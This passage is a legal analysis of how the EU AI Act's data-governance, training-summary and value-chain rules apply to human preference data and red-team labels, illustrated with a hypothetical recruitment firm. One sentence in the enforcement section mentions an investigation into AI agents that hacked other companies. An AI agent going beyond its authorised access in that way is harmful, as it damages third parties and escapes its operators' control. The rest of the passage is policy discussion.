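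Article 55 sets a standard for the method of evaluation but not for the data. A laboratory could direct all its attacks at one serious danger without having to show that they were representative, which may be sensible if that danger is the systemic risk in question. In practice, good evaluation methods do impose some requirements on data. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that promote external validity, meaning that results hold outside the test. These are suggestions, and ignoring them would not breach Article 10.

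The firm also cannot rely on the supplier's tests in place of its own. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) concerns models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". A supplier that has tested its model for large-scale dangers may never have tried to make it mark down older applicants. Nolte and colleagues add that Article 55 requires cybersecurity for these models but has no counterpart to the robustness duty in Article 15(4), so the supplier need not have tested how the model performs on unusual but non-malicious data.

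### How often safety labellers disagree

Article 10 requires a red-team label to be free of errors as far as possible, whichever class it falls into. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of Articles 9 to 15, lists inaccurate data labels among the risks that Article 10(2)(c) addresses. But people often disagree about whether an output is harmful, and then it is unclear which label is wrong.

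Researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two labellers each call 20 per cent of outputs harmful, they would agree on 68 per cent of outputs by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80 per cent, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

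*DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, found an average kappa of 0.31, with values from 0.10 to 0.72. Pairs of annotators labelled 525 model responses harmful or safe and disagreed on 143 of them, or 27 per cent. A fifth rater then judged 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe. The harm rate was 17.5 per cent among the responses the annotators agreed on, and 23.6 per cent once the disputed ones were included. If a provider had set a maximum harm rate of 20 per cent, it would have met that limit only by discarding the disputed responses.

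*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a higher kappa of 0.55, from 945 pairs of judgements on 225 prompts. The prompts were unusually hard, because the researchers drew them from cases that a strong safety filter had misclassified. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on a four-point scale of harm. That is reassuring if a firm uses a graded score, but less so if it has to classify each prompt as either harmful or harmless.

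How often annotators agree also depends heavily on the subject. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of red-teaming tests. They disagreed about the intent behind a conversation in 30.1% of cases for non-violent crime, but in only 4.3% for harassment. Three language models given the same detailed definitions disagreed less often, in 8.4% and 3.8% of cases. Agreement among models is weak evidence of accuracy, though, since they may all make the same mistake.

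Models disagree with one another too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 per cent of samples from BeaverTails, a data set of safety labels. The study infers that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. This is a rough estimate because nobody repeated the labelling, but it suggests how much the labels can depend on who assigns them.

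Carelessness doesn't explain all of this disagreement. In *DisaBench*, the types of harm annotators rated worst matched their own experience of disability. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety labels for generated images, likewise argues that labellers' judgements reflect their social background. Deleting every disputed label would make a data set look cleaner but could remove the cases where only some people can see the harm.

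The recruitment firm risks a test result that depends on who settles disputes over labels. Suppose it decides in advance, as Article 9(8) requires, to release the assistant only if no more than ten of the 200 attacks (5 per cent) succeed. Two people label every output. They agree that six are harmful and disagree about another 14, so the success rate could be anywhere from 3 to 10 per cent. The firm should fix its method for settling disputes before it runs the test, because otherwise it could pick whichever method gives the result it wants.

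## What the Commission has said about human feedback data

The European Commission has dealt with human feedback data most directly in its guidance on the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes judgements from paid raters in that content. Article 10 is a separate provision with its own purpose, so the guidance helps to interpret it only if the Commission's reasoning also applies there.

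### Which training the summary covers

Every provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights.

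Point 13 of the notice extends the summary to all stages of training, "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends, and human feedback is one of the main ways to do this. Point 13 also includes all types of data, whether or not copyright or another right protects them. A provider therefore can't leave its preference comparisons out of the summary on the ground that copyright doesn't protect them.

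The same point excludes from the summary data that a model only processes while in use, unless the model actively learns from them. The Commission's example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents to answer a question. The Commission bases the exclusion on the express reference to "training" in Article 53(1)(d). On this approach, a thumbs-down in a log is outside the summary until the provider trains on it. Under the definitions in Article 3, it would also not be training data until then.

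Ratings used only for evaluation are probably outside the summary too. The template has no section for validation or testing data, so a laboratory that keeps 500 comparisons to choose between versions of its model has no obvious place to report them. Red-team labels belong in the summary if the provider uses them to teach the model to refuse requests. If the provider uses them only to train a separate safety filter, it could argue that it did not train the model on them.

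### Where feedback belongs in the template

Section 2 of the template divides training data by source. A provider normally reports each data set once, in the most relevant category, but synthetic data are an exception. Human feedback can fall under any of several categories, depending on how the provider obtained it.

| Records | Section of the template | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|---|
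| Judgements from raters whom the provider commissioned | 2.6, other sources | That it used such data, and a narrative description |
| A finished feedback data set obtained privately from another company | 2.2.2, private data sets | The name, if publicly known; otherwise the general type of content and its language |
| Users' ratings and conversations | 2.4, user data | Whether it trained on them, the products they came from, and whether they are text, images or something else |
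| Judgements that an AI model generated | 2.5, synthetic data | The models that generated them, with some further information if those models are not on the market |
| A free public data set of comparisons | 2.1, public data sets | The name and a link if the set is large; otherwise a general description |

Section 2.6 is the most relevant to human feedback. Its examples include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". The second phrase is imprecise, since people do not generate data through reinforcement learning, but in context it most naturally refers to human feedback. Written demonstrations would also fit here if the provider commissioned them.

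Which section applies is less clear when a laboratory hires another company to run its rating work. If that company collects comparisons to the laboratory's specifications, the laboratory has in effect commissioned the raters, and Section 2.6 fits best. If the laboratory buys a dataset the company was already selling, Section 2.2.2 fits better. The choice affects what the public learns, because Section 2.2.2 requires information about content and language, while Section 2.6 lets the provider decide what to include in its narrative.

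A single comparison can also combine two sources, when a model writes the answers and a person chooses between them. Section 2.5 covers synthetic data made to train a model directly on another model's outputs, and Section 2.6 covers the human choice. Since synthetic data are exempt from the rule that a data set be reported only once, the provider could reasonably mention such comparisons in both sections.

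The European Commission excludes user data from Section 2.4 if customers supply it to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. For example, if employers gave their own ratings to the recruitment firm's supplier so that it could produce a specialised version of its model, the supplier would not report those ratings as user data.

A company that modifies another provider's model may become the provider of the resulting model. Its summary then covers only the content it used for the modification and names the original model. If the company trained only on preference comparisons, the whole summary would be about human feedback. Providers that train their own models further must update their summaries every six months if the new data require it, or sooner if the change is material.

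### What providers can leave out

A summary can comply with the template and still omit almost everything needed to judge the quality of human feedback. If the recruitment firm's supplier paid 2,000 people for a million preference comparisons, it would have to disclose that it used such data and describe the data in a narrative. But the template has no field for how many raters there were, where they lived, what they were paid, what guidance they received or how often they disagreed.

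Section 1.3 of the template has the field closest to a question about raters. In it, providers describe other characteristics of their training data, such as "national/regional or demographic specificities", but only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. The field concerns the training data as a whole, so a provider could mention that most of its raters lived in two countries, or it could describe its web pages instead. Casper and colleagues reported the figures on rater nationality and age that OpenAI published for its 2022 work. These go well beyond what the template requires.

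The European Commission also does not require providers to give the exact mix of sources. For text, providers choose one of three size ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At 1,000 tokens each, the supplier's million comparisons would total a billion tokens, or 0.01 per cent of 10 trillion. Adding or removing all of them would almost never change a large model's range.

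Size also determines whether a provider has to name a public data set. It has to do so only if the set makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type it used. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, hundreds of times the size of a million comparisons. This rule works badly for feedback, which can change a model's behaviour considerably despite its small volume, though it may be a sensible way to tell publishers where most of the text came from.

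The template does not require a bias test either. In point 10 of the notice, the Commission hopes that information about training content will help companies that build on a model assess how diverse the data is and, where appropriate, take measures against discrimination. But if the supplier says only that it used "human preference data", those companies cannot tell whose preferences the data reflects.

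The Commission made some of these omissions deliberately to protect trade secrets, including exactly how providers curate data and train their models. Guidance for raters can reveal a good deal about both. Publishing the number of raters or the countries they live in seems less likely to reveal a trade secret.

Before the Commission finalised the template, the non-profits Open Future and Mozilla proposed one. *EU Training Data Transparency*, a commentary on that proposal by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, warned against using one format for every kind of training data. It said that data purchased from data workers and data used for fine-tuning, for example, need different documentation from web pages. The adopted template distinguishes between sources, but it puts commissioned human labels in a catch-all category with books and images that providers digitised themselves.

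Under Annex XI, the AI Office could ask the supplier how it obtained and selected its million comparisons, but the supplier would not have to publish the answer.

### What providers have written about human feedback

Several large providers acknowledge preference data in their summaries, though not always where the template puts it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the general description of both its text and its images. But Section 2.6, which covers commissioned labels, mentions only physical texts that Anthropic acquired.

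Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, has a similar arrangement. In Section 1.3, Google divides its post-training data into instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data". In Section 2.6, it refers to data sets that it acquires or generates in the course of business, or obtains "directly from its workforce". The last phrase could include feedback from raters, but it could equally mean documents that employees wrote.

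OpenAI uses Section 2.6 for commissioned human work. It writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks. Its example is data that experienced professionals made to represent real office work. That sounds more like demonstrations or sample tasks than comparisons, and OpenAI doesn't mention ratings or preferences.

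Two other companies, including Meta, answered "No" when asked whether they had used sources outside Sections 2.1 to 2.5. Yet Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Muse Spark describes the data as "curated and enriched by external vendor networks" and by Meta's own staff, and it lists "ratings" among the curation methods. Section 2.6 would seem to apply if people were rating the model's answers, but Meta could regard the ratings as part of data preparation if people were only rating web pages to decide which to keep.

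The French company Mistral AI also answered "No". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for one of its Ministral 3 models lists "human-curated" data sets from third parties under Section 2.2.2. That is the right section if Mistral bought finished data sets, but less clearly so if it specified what the vendors' workers should label.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5, an open model, the Swiss National AI Institute answered "No" under Section 2.6 and did not mention human feedback. It answered "Yes" to synthetic data but did not name the models that generated it. The institute is unusually open in other ways. It names and links to its main data sets, and it publishes, or promises to publish, the code it used to prepare the pre-training and post-training data. An outsider with enough technical skill could learn more from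 that code than from the summary.

Anthropic and OpenAI say a little more about user data. Anthropic says it may train on a chat when a user reports feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. It does not specify whether the rating itself is a training signal or only gives the company access to the conversation. OpenAI says it may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, but does not distinguish ratings from ordinary messages.

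None of these six providers says how many comparisons or raters it used, or describes the guidance its raters received. Trade secrecy cannot explain everything they left out, because some of them reveal more elsewhere. In its notice on model training, Anthropic explains that human reviewers evaluate several answers to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' transparency, quotes an Anthropic document on the earlier Claude 4 models that lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" as sources of data. OpenAI likewise names "human trainers" as a source in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5. Both companies could have included a sentence like these in Section 2.6 without disclosing anything new.

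### Studies of the published summaries

Providers were slow to publish summaries. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. In December 2025, Open Future wrote in an opinion piece, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that it could find no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 line or Mistral's 3-series models.

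Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading them, with six criteria based on seven earlier studies of documentation quality. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. The method divides these criteria into 242 checks.

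*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that four of the five summaries passed. The one for Microsoft's Phi model failed, while an earlier version of Apertus received straight A's. The paper argues that if small open-source teams can produce a good summary, well-funded laboratories can too.

The number of summaries has since grown quickly. The AI Accountability Lab, which continues the study in *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 by early December 2026. It had graded 64 and was still evaluating the rest. It also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but had none it could find. That list is preliminary. The lab says finding summaries is the hardest part of its work, so some of the missing ones may exist.

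The grades for the six summaries discussed above are as follows.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Ministral 3 3B | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |

These grades are a poor measure of how open a company is about human feedback. Apertus has the best grades of the six, although its summary contains nothing on the subject. Claude Opus 5 has a low grade for usefulness, even though Anthropic explicitly mentions preference data. This is largely because only 28 of the 242 checks, about 12 per cent, concern Sections 2.5 and 2.6, and Blankvoort and colleagues assess those two sections together. A provider can therefore do well overall while disclosing very little about its raters.

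In AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the combined section on synthetic and other data scored 51 per cent for transparency and 41 per cent for usefulness, compared with 56 and 49 per cent for the whole document. One complaint was that Anthropic had not listed the models that generated its synthetic data. The lab came closer to the issue of representativeness in its assessment of an earlier OpenAI summary, for GPT-5.5, where it noted that OpenAI had given no national, regional or demographic characteristics of its training data.

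### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not penalise a provider for publishing a vague summary, or none, until 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for a missing or inadequate summary is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

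The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports two sets of formal requests for information, one on safety and security and one on transparency and copyright. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or taken part in informal talks with the office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

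The transparency requests therefore do not test whether a brief reference to preference data is sufficient. The best-known investigation of the autumn does not test this either. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes that investigation, which concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other companies.

The AI Office could still question a provider's answer in Section 2.6. Under point 26 of the notice, it may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and ask for corrections, although it will not examine individual works. If a provider had commissioned thousands of comparisons, reported them nowhere and answered "No" in Section 2.6, the AI Office could establish the error fairly easily from the provider's own records.

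### Whether the same reasoning applies to Article 10

The notice gives some support to the broad reading of Article 10. The Commission interpreted "training" in the Act to include post-training, alignment and human labels. Readers normally expect a word to have the same meaning throughout a law. A provider that wanted to exclude preference comparisons from Article 10 would have to explain why they count as training content in Chapter V but not as training data in Chapter III.

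The Commission excluded data that a model processes only in use, unless the model learns from that data. It relied on the word "training", and so on what providers use the data for, as Article 3(29) does. It could instead have relied on copyright, the main concern of recital 107, and excluded records in which nobody is likely to hold rights.

The template is also relevant to the dispute over reward models. Section 2.5 describes synthetic data for training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model", and gives AI feedback through reinforcement learning as an example. In that technique, the AI judgements often affect the released model only through a reward model's scores. The Commission still treats these judgements as data for training the released model, and Section 2.6 treats human data from reinforcement learning the same way. That counts against the literal reading of Article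 3(29), which would exclude comparisons used only to train a reward model.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Article 53(1)(d) refers to content used to train a general-purpose model. The notice does not interpret the words "its learnable parameters" in Article 3(29). Section 2.5 is a heading in a form, and its drafters may not have considered which model's parameters each judgement adjusts.

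Treating feedback as training data also has different consequences under the two provisions. For the public summary, a provider only has to add a few sentences, so a wide meaning of "training" is easy to accept there. Under Article 10, the same classification would bring the duties on bias and representativeness, so a court might be more cautious about a wide meaning. However, point 10 of the notice shows that the two provisions share at least one aim, preventing discrimination.

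The template requires no bias test even for web pages and books, which nobody doubts are training data. The absence of a test therefore does not support the narrow reading.

The legal status of the documents limits the inference further. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must use the template, which is the "sole guidance" for public summaries. That obligation comes from Article 53(1)(d) and covers only the summary. The Court of Justice could accept the Commission's view of Article 53 and still read Article 10 more narrowly.

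The notice may matter most where one company provides both the model and the high-risk system. According to an article on Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems built by the same provider as the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. If Anthropic sold a recruitment tool based on Claude, the AI Office would probably oversee its duties for both the model and the tool. Anthropic has publicly described preference data as part of its model's "training corpus", so it would be awkward for the company to tell the same office that those records were not training data. The invented recruitment firm, which builds on another company's model, would deal with a national authority that has not written its own notice.

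The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain which systems are high-risk, not what Article 10 requires of their data, so they leave the issue open. The Commission could better resolve it in guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves. A useful answer would have to address both "training" and "its learnable parameters", because a provider with a separate reward model could accept everything in the 2025 notice and still dispute whether its preference comparisons trained the system it sells.

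## When a general-purpose model's feedback data reach a high-risk system

The recruitment firm's supplier trained its general-purpose model on comparisons about many subjects. As long as the supplier sells only the model, it has no Article 10 duties for those comparisons. But they helped set the parameters inside the recruitment assistant, so they influence every summary it writes. Whether anyone has to check them under Article 10 depends on how the model comes to be used in the high-risk system and who counts as that system's provider.

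The table assumes the broad reading of Article 10, under which feedback can be training data.

| How the model reaches the high-risk use | Who owes the Article 10 duties | Feedback data at issue | Can that company see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's maker sells its own recruitment tool | The maker | All comparisons used to train the model and the tool | Yes |
| A firm fine-tunes a licensed model on its own comparisons | The firm | Its own comparisons; arguably the supplier's | Only its own |
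| A firm adds only prompts or documents | The firm | Its testing data; arguably the supplier's comparisons | Only its testing data |
| A company sells a general chatbot for every use | That company, under the Commission's draft guidelines | All comparisons behind the chatbot | Yes, if it also made the model |
| A customer turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool | The customer | Its testing data; arguably the comparisons behind the chatbot | Only its testing data |

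### The model's maker sells its own high-risk system

If the supplier launches a rival recruitment assistant under its own name, it must meet Article 10 for that assistant. The preference comparisons it used for its general-purpose model count as training data because they helped to fit parameters that the assistant uses.

Article 3(29) defines training data by their use in training an AI system and sets no condition on timing. The parameters of a model inside a system are also parameters of the system. The supplier would therefore have a weak objection if it argued that it trained only a model and that the assistant did not exist when the raters made their choices. If the objection succeeded, a company could avoid Article 10 by finishing the model before adding an interface, which is how companies normally build these products.

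The supplier's main difficulty is relevance, which under Article 10(3) depends on the system's purpose. Most of the supplier's comparisons may concern computer code or recipes. The supplier can add comparisons about recruitment, since several data sets may meet the standard together, and it has all the records it needs to decide what is missing.

The AI Office would normally supervise this product, because the supplier made both the model and the system. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's Digital Omnibus, the office also has exclusive competence when the model and system come from different providers within the same undertaking. The supplier therefore could not choose a national supervisor by having a subsidiary sell the assistant. Exceptions apply, particularly for sectors with their own supervisors, and national authorities still oversee outside employers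 that use the assistant. If national authorities ask the office to act, it has four months to tell them whether it will and, if not, why.

A single supervisor could therefore examine both the supplier's model documentation and its Article 10 records, whereas the recruitment firm and its supplier answer to different supervisors.

### A downstream provider fine-tunes the model

The recruitment firm must meet the Article 10 duties for its own assistant. Those duties are easiest to meet for its 20,000 comparisons, because the firm chose the raters, wrote their guidance and kept the records.

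Fine-tuning could also make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model, with duties under Chapter V. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) cites Commission guidelines under which this happens only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training on comparisons of CV summaries is unlikely to do that.

It is harder to decide whether the supplier's comparisons are training data for the firm's assistant. They helped fit parameters that the finished product still contains. Some developers fine-tune a model by adding a small set of new parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In that case, almost all the parameter values in the product come from the supplier's training.

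The firm can reply that Article 10(1) concerns the data sets on the basis of which a provider develops its system, and that it developed the assistant on the basis of its own comparisons and a finished, licensed model. The supplier used its own comparisons to build a general tool, like the speech recogniser that turns interviews into text. The analogy is imperfect because the speech recogniser is not part of the released assistant, while the licensed model is the core of it. The text of Article 10(1) supports either answer.

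The supplier's feedback can also enter the product after release. Schnurr lists "post-training on new human feedback" among the changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks, and one of the paper's examples is a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer version. If the recruitment firm's supplier retires the old model, the firm has to move to one trained on new comparisons by raters the firm knows nothing about. If the firm did not plan for this change in its conformity assessment and the new model affects compliance, the firm has to repeat the assessment.

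### A downstream provider adds only prompts or documents

Many companies build products on a language model without doing any training themselves. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed any of the model's parameters.

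Article 10 could apply to this company in full or only in part. Paragraph 1 applies all the quality criteria to high-risk systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". Under paragraph 6, the criteria apply only to testing data if a high-risk system is developed without such techniques.

The case for applying paragraph 6 starts with the word "development". The company developed its tool by writing a prompt and connecting some software, without using any training technique. It also has no training data to examine, which is presumably why the legislators included paragraph 6. A court would hesitate to read the Act as requiring a company to check records that it does not have and cannot demand. Chapter V also supports this view, since it gives model makers their own rules on documenting data.

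Paragraph 1, however, describes the system and does not require its provider to have trained the model. A recruiting tool that depends on a language model uses a trained model. The usual example for paragraph 6 is a program that applies rules engineers wrote by hand, which has no learned parameters. A language model has billions, and a company that builds on one without ever seeing the training data knows less about how its product works than those engineers know about theirs.

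The Act's definition of a provider also includes a company that "has an AI system … developed", so a company could not avoid paragraph 1 by paying a contractor to train its system. This argument does not extend as easily to a company that licenses a finished model used by thousands of others, because it did not commission that model.

Applying paragraph 1 would have better consequences than applying paragraph 6. If paragraph 6 applied, the recruitment firm could avoid most of Article 10 by dropping its 20,000 comparisons and relying on a prompt. It would then have done less to adapt the model to recruitment, and nobody would have to check the supplier's comparisons for that use. A firm that collected comparisons to make its summaries fairer would also take on more duties than a competitor that collected none.

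Whether paragraph 1 or paragraph 6 applies also affects data that the company can see. Suppose it tries ten prompts and uses 500 comparisons to pick the best. Those comparisons tune a setting that is not a learned parameter, so they resemble validation data, which paragraph 1 covers and paragraph 6 does not. The same 500 comparisons would therefore fall under Article 10 if the company had also fine-tuned the model, but not if it had only written prompts.

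The legislators did not resolve this question when they replaced both paragraphs in 2026, although products of this kind were common by then. The distinction dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models, so the Commission was probably not thinking of licensed language models.

On balance, the wording favours applying paragraph 1, because a tool built on a language model is hard to describe as a system that does not use techniques involving training. The argument from "development" is still credible, and a provider that relied on it would have a reasonable case for a low fine if a court later disagreed. Even under paragraph 1, the provider could argue, as a firm that fine-tunes could, that the supplier's comparisons are not part of the data on which it based its own system.

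Splitting the product into separate systems would probably not help. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines classify linked AI systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If a company combined a prompted summariser with a ranking model it had trained, developing the combined product would involve training, so the company would find it hard to invoke paragraph 6 for the summariser alone.

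Prompts and documents can contain human judgements. The company might put 20 old comparisons into the prompt as examples of good and bad summaries, or let the tool look up recruiters' comments on past applicants. The model processes this material during use without changing its parameters, so the material is input data. A bias in the examples could still affect every applicant.

Article 10 does not cover such material, but Article 26(4), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, has a similar rule for deployers, the organisations that use a system. A deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over them. This duty applies to an employer that loads its own recruiters' comments into the tool. If the company that sells the tool supplies the examples, that company has only more general duties, such as risk management,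 because Article 26(4) does not apply to it.

### A chatbot marketed for every use

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody deliberately built a recruitment product. A general chatbot can also rank applicants, even if its provider never mentions recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make the provider's own materials decisive in classifying such a chatbot.

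Under point 12 of the draft, the Commission would look at how a provider presents its system in instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales materials and technical documentation. If these describe the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses. The system would then be high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted them.

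The chatbot's provider would have to check the comparisons in its feedback data against every high-risk use it had failed to exclude. The Council's 2022 proposal raised the same difficulty. A laboratory that sells a chatbot based on its own model can at least inspect its comparisons. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model, as Microsoft does with Copilot, might have the same duties but no records of the comparisons to check.

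Point 12 goes rather far. Article 25(1)(c) refers to general-purpose systems that "have not been classified as high-risk" until somebody changes their purpose, so the legislators expected some general chatbots to remain outside the high-risk rules. The draft lets providers exclude high-risk uses, but a provider that doesn't mention them risks having its system classified as high-risk. Most providers would probably respond by adding clear exclusions, and the duty to comply would then pass to any customer who ignored them.

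The guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, extended the consultation to 23 July. On the last day, sixteen arbitral institutions warned that the draft could impose duties on the wrong actors. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but apparently it had not done so by early December. Even the final version will not bind the Court of Justice. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

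### A customer changes the system's purpose

Suppose a retailer licenses a chatbot whose provider has clearly excluded its use in recruitment, and the retailer's human resources department then sets it up to rank applicants. Under Article 25(1)(c), the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The original provider is no longer treated as the provider of that specific system.

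The retailer must now meet the Article 10 duties, but it has no preference comparisons of its own and has never seen those used to train the chatbot. The dispute over paragraph 6 therefore matters as much to the retailer as to a software company that writes prompts. Many employers in this position may not know that they have become providers.

Less deliberate uses are harder to classify. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some recruiters use to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills while still ranking them by hand. If such use were enough to make the assistant high-risk, many ordinary employers could owe data governance duties for preference comparisons they cannot obtain. Schnurr considers a low threshold hard to reconcile with the Act's risk-based approach.

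Article 25(1)(b) instead applies when somebody substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. In one of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants, then reconfigures it to assess existing employees for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. If the retailer had bought the recruitment firm's assistant and modified it in this way, it would become the provider of the modified version. That version would still have been trained on the firm's 20,000 comparisons, but the raters judged summaries of applicants' CVs and never saw a performance review. The retailer would have to consider whether those judgements suited the new purpose.

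Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help the new one. The Omnibus text that the European Parliament and Council adopted specifies that this help includes, where relevant, documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the high-risk provider's duties, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The high-risk provider's duties include complying with Article 10, so the documentation should cover the data.

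The promotion case is easier in practice because the recruitment firm already had to keep Article 10 records and can hand them over. The provider of a general chatbot that was never high-risk may have no such records. If the provider clearly specified that customers were not to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, that exclusion can keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category, and the provider owes no help under Article 25(2) to a customer who ignores it. This seems fair to the provider, but it leaves the customer to protect applicants, even though the customer knows less about how the chatbot was trained.

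### What a supplier has to share

One of the two main ways downstream providers can learn about a supplier's feedback data is through the documentation that model makers must give them under Article 53(1)(b). Annex XII requires this documentation to cover at least the type, origin and curation of training, testing and validation data, where applicable.

The recruitment firm could cite these words to ask whether the supplier trained on human comparisons, whether contractors or users made them, and how the supplier filtered them. It could also argue for more than the minimum, because Article 53(1)(b) requires documentation that enables downstream providers to comply with their own obligations. But the same provision protects trade secrets, and the supplier would probably say that these include its rater guidance.

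The other way is Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that negotiators in the European Parliament wanted to extend cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models. The final Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier may provide, which removes a possible argument that Article 25(4) did not apply to these makers.

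Article 25(4) is potentially much wider than Annex XII because it depends on what the downstream provider needs. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests what suppliers may share for Article 10. The list covers:

- the type and general content of the data;
- any quality checks and bias corrections;
- data governance practices at each stage;
- where available, quality metrics, records of what the data sets contain, known gaps and the results of bias assessments.

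If the supplier trained the model, Schnurr would have the supplier give this information separately for training, validation and testing data. The records of what the data sets contain would be most useful to the recruitment firm, since they might show how many comparisons concerned CVs or jobs. The paper does not single out preference data.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to requests that are necessary for a specific obligation, and considers a request easier to justify the more the component affects the system's risks. The recruitment firm should be able to justify its request easily, because the licensed model writes the summaries. But Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. If the firm rented the model through a cloud company, its contract would be with that company, which would have to obtain the information from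 the model's maker.

That limit is narrower than the wording of Article 25(4), which refers to any third party that supplies a model used in a high-risk system. Schnurr's practical reason is that a company cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. Microsoft and Apple are among the members of CERRE, the think tank behind the paper, that supported this series, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views. Their support may be relevant because a narrow duty would suit large suppliers.

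Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, as Osborne Clarke's copy of the article shows. Paragraph 3 does not concern information sharing, so the reference to it may be a drafting slip. Recital 88 does protect suppliers' trade secrets under paragraph 4, and general trade-secret law applies anyway, so the firm cannot read much into the omission.

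Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b) unless the model poses systemic risk, but Article 25(4) still applies to general-purpose models under an open-source licence. These developers may never learn who has downloaded their models. Some, however, publish their preference data, so a downstream provider can inspect the comparisons without asking.

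### Why the information may not be enough

Suppose the supplier has a million comparisons from 2,000 raters. To meet Annex XII, it might state that it used text comparisons from contracted raters and removed duplicates and low-quality entries. This would be accurate, but the firm would still not know whether five or 5,000 of the comparisons concerned job applications, so it could not judge whether the data were relevant to recruitment, let alone sufficiently representative. The public training summary would add little.

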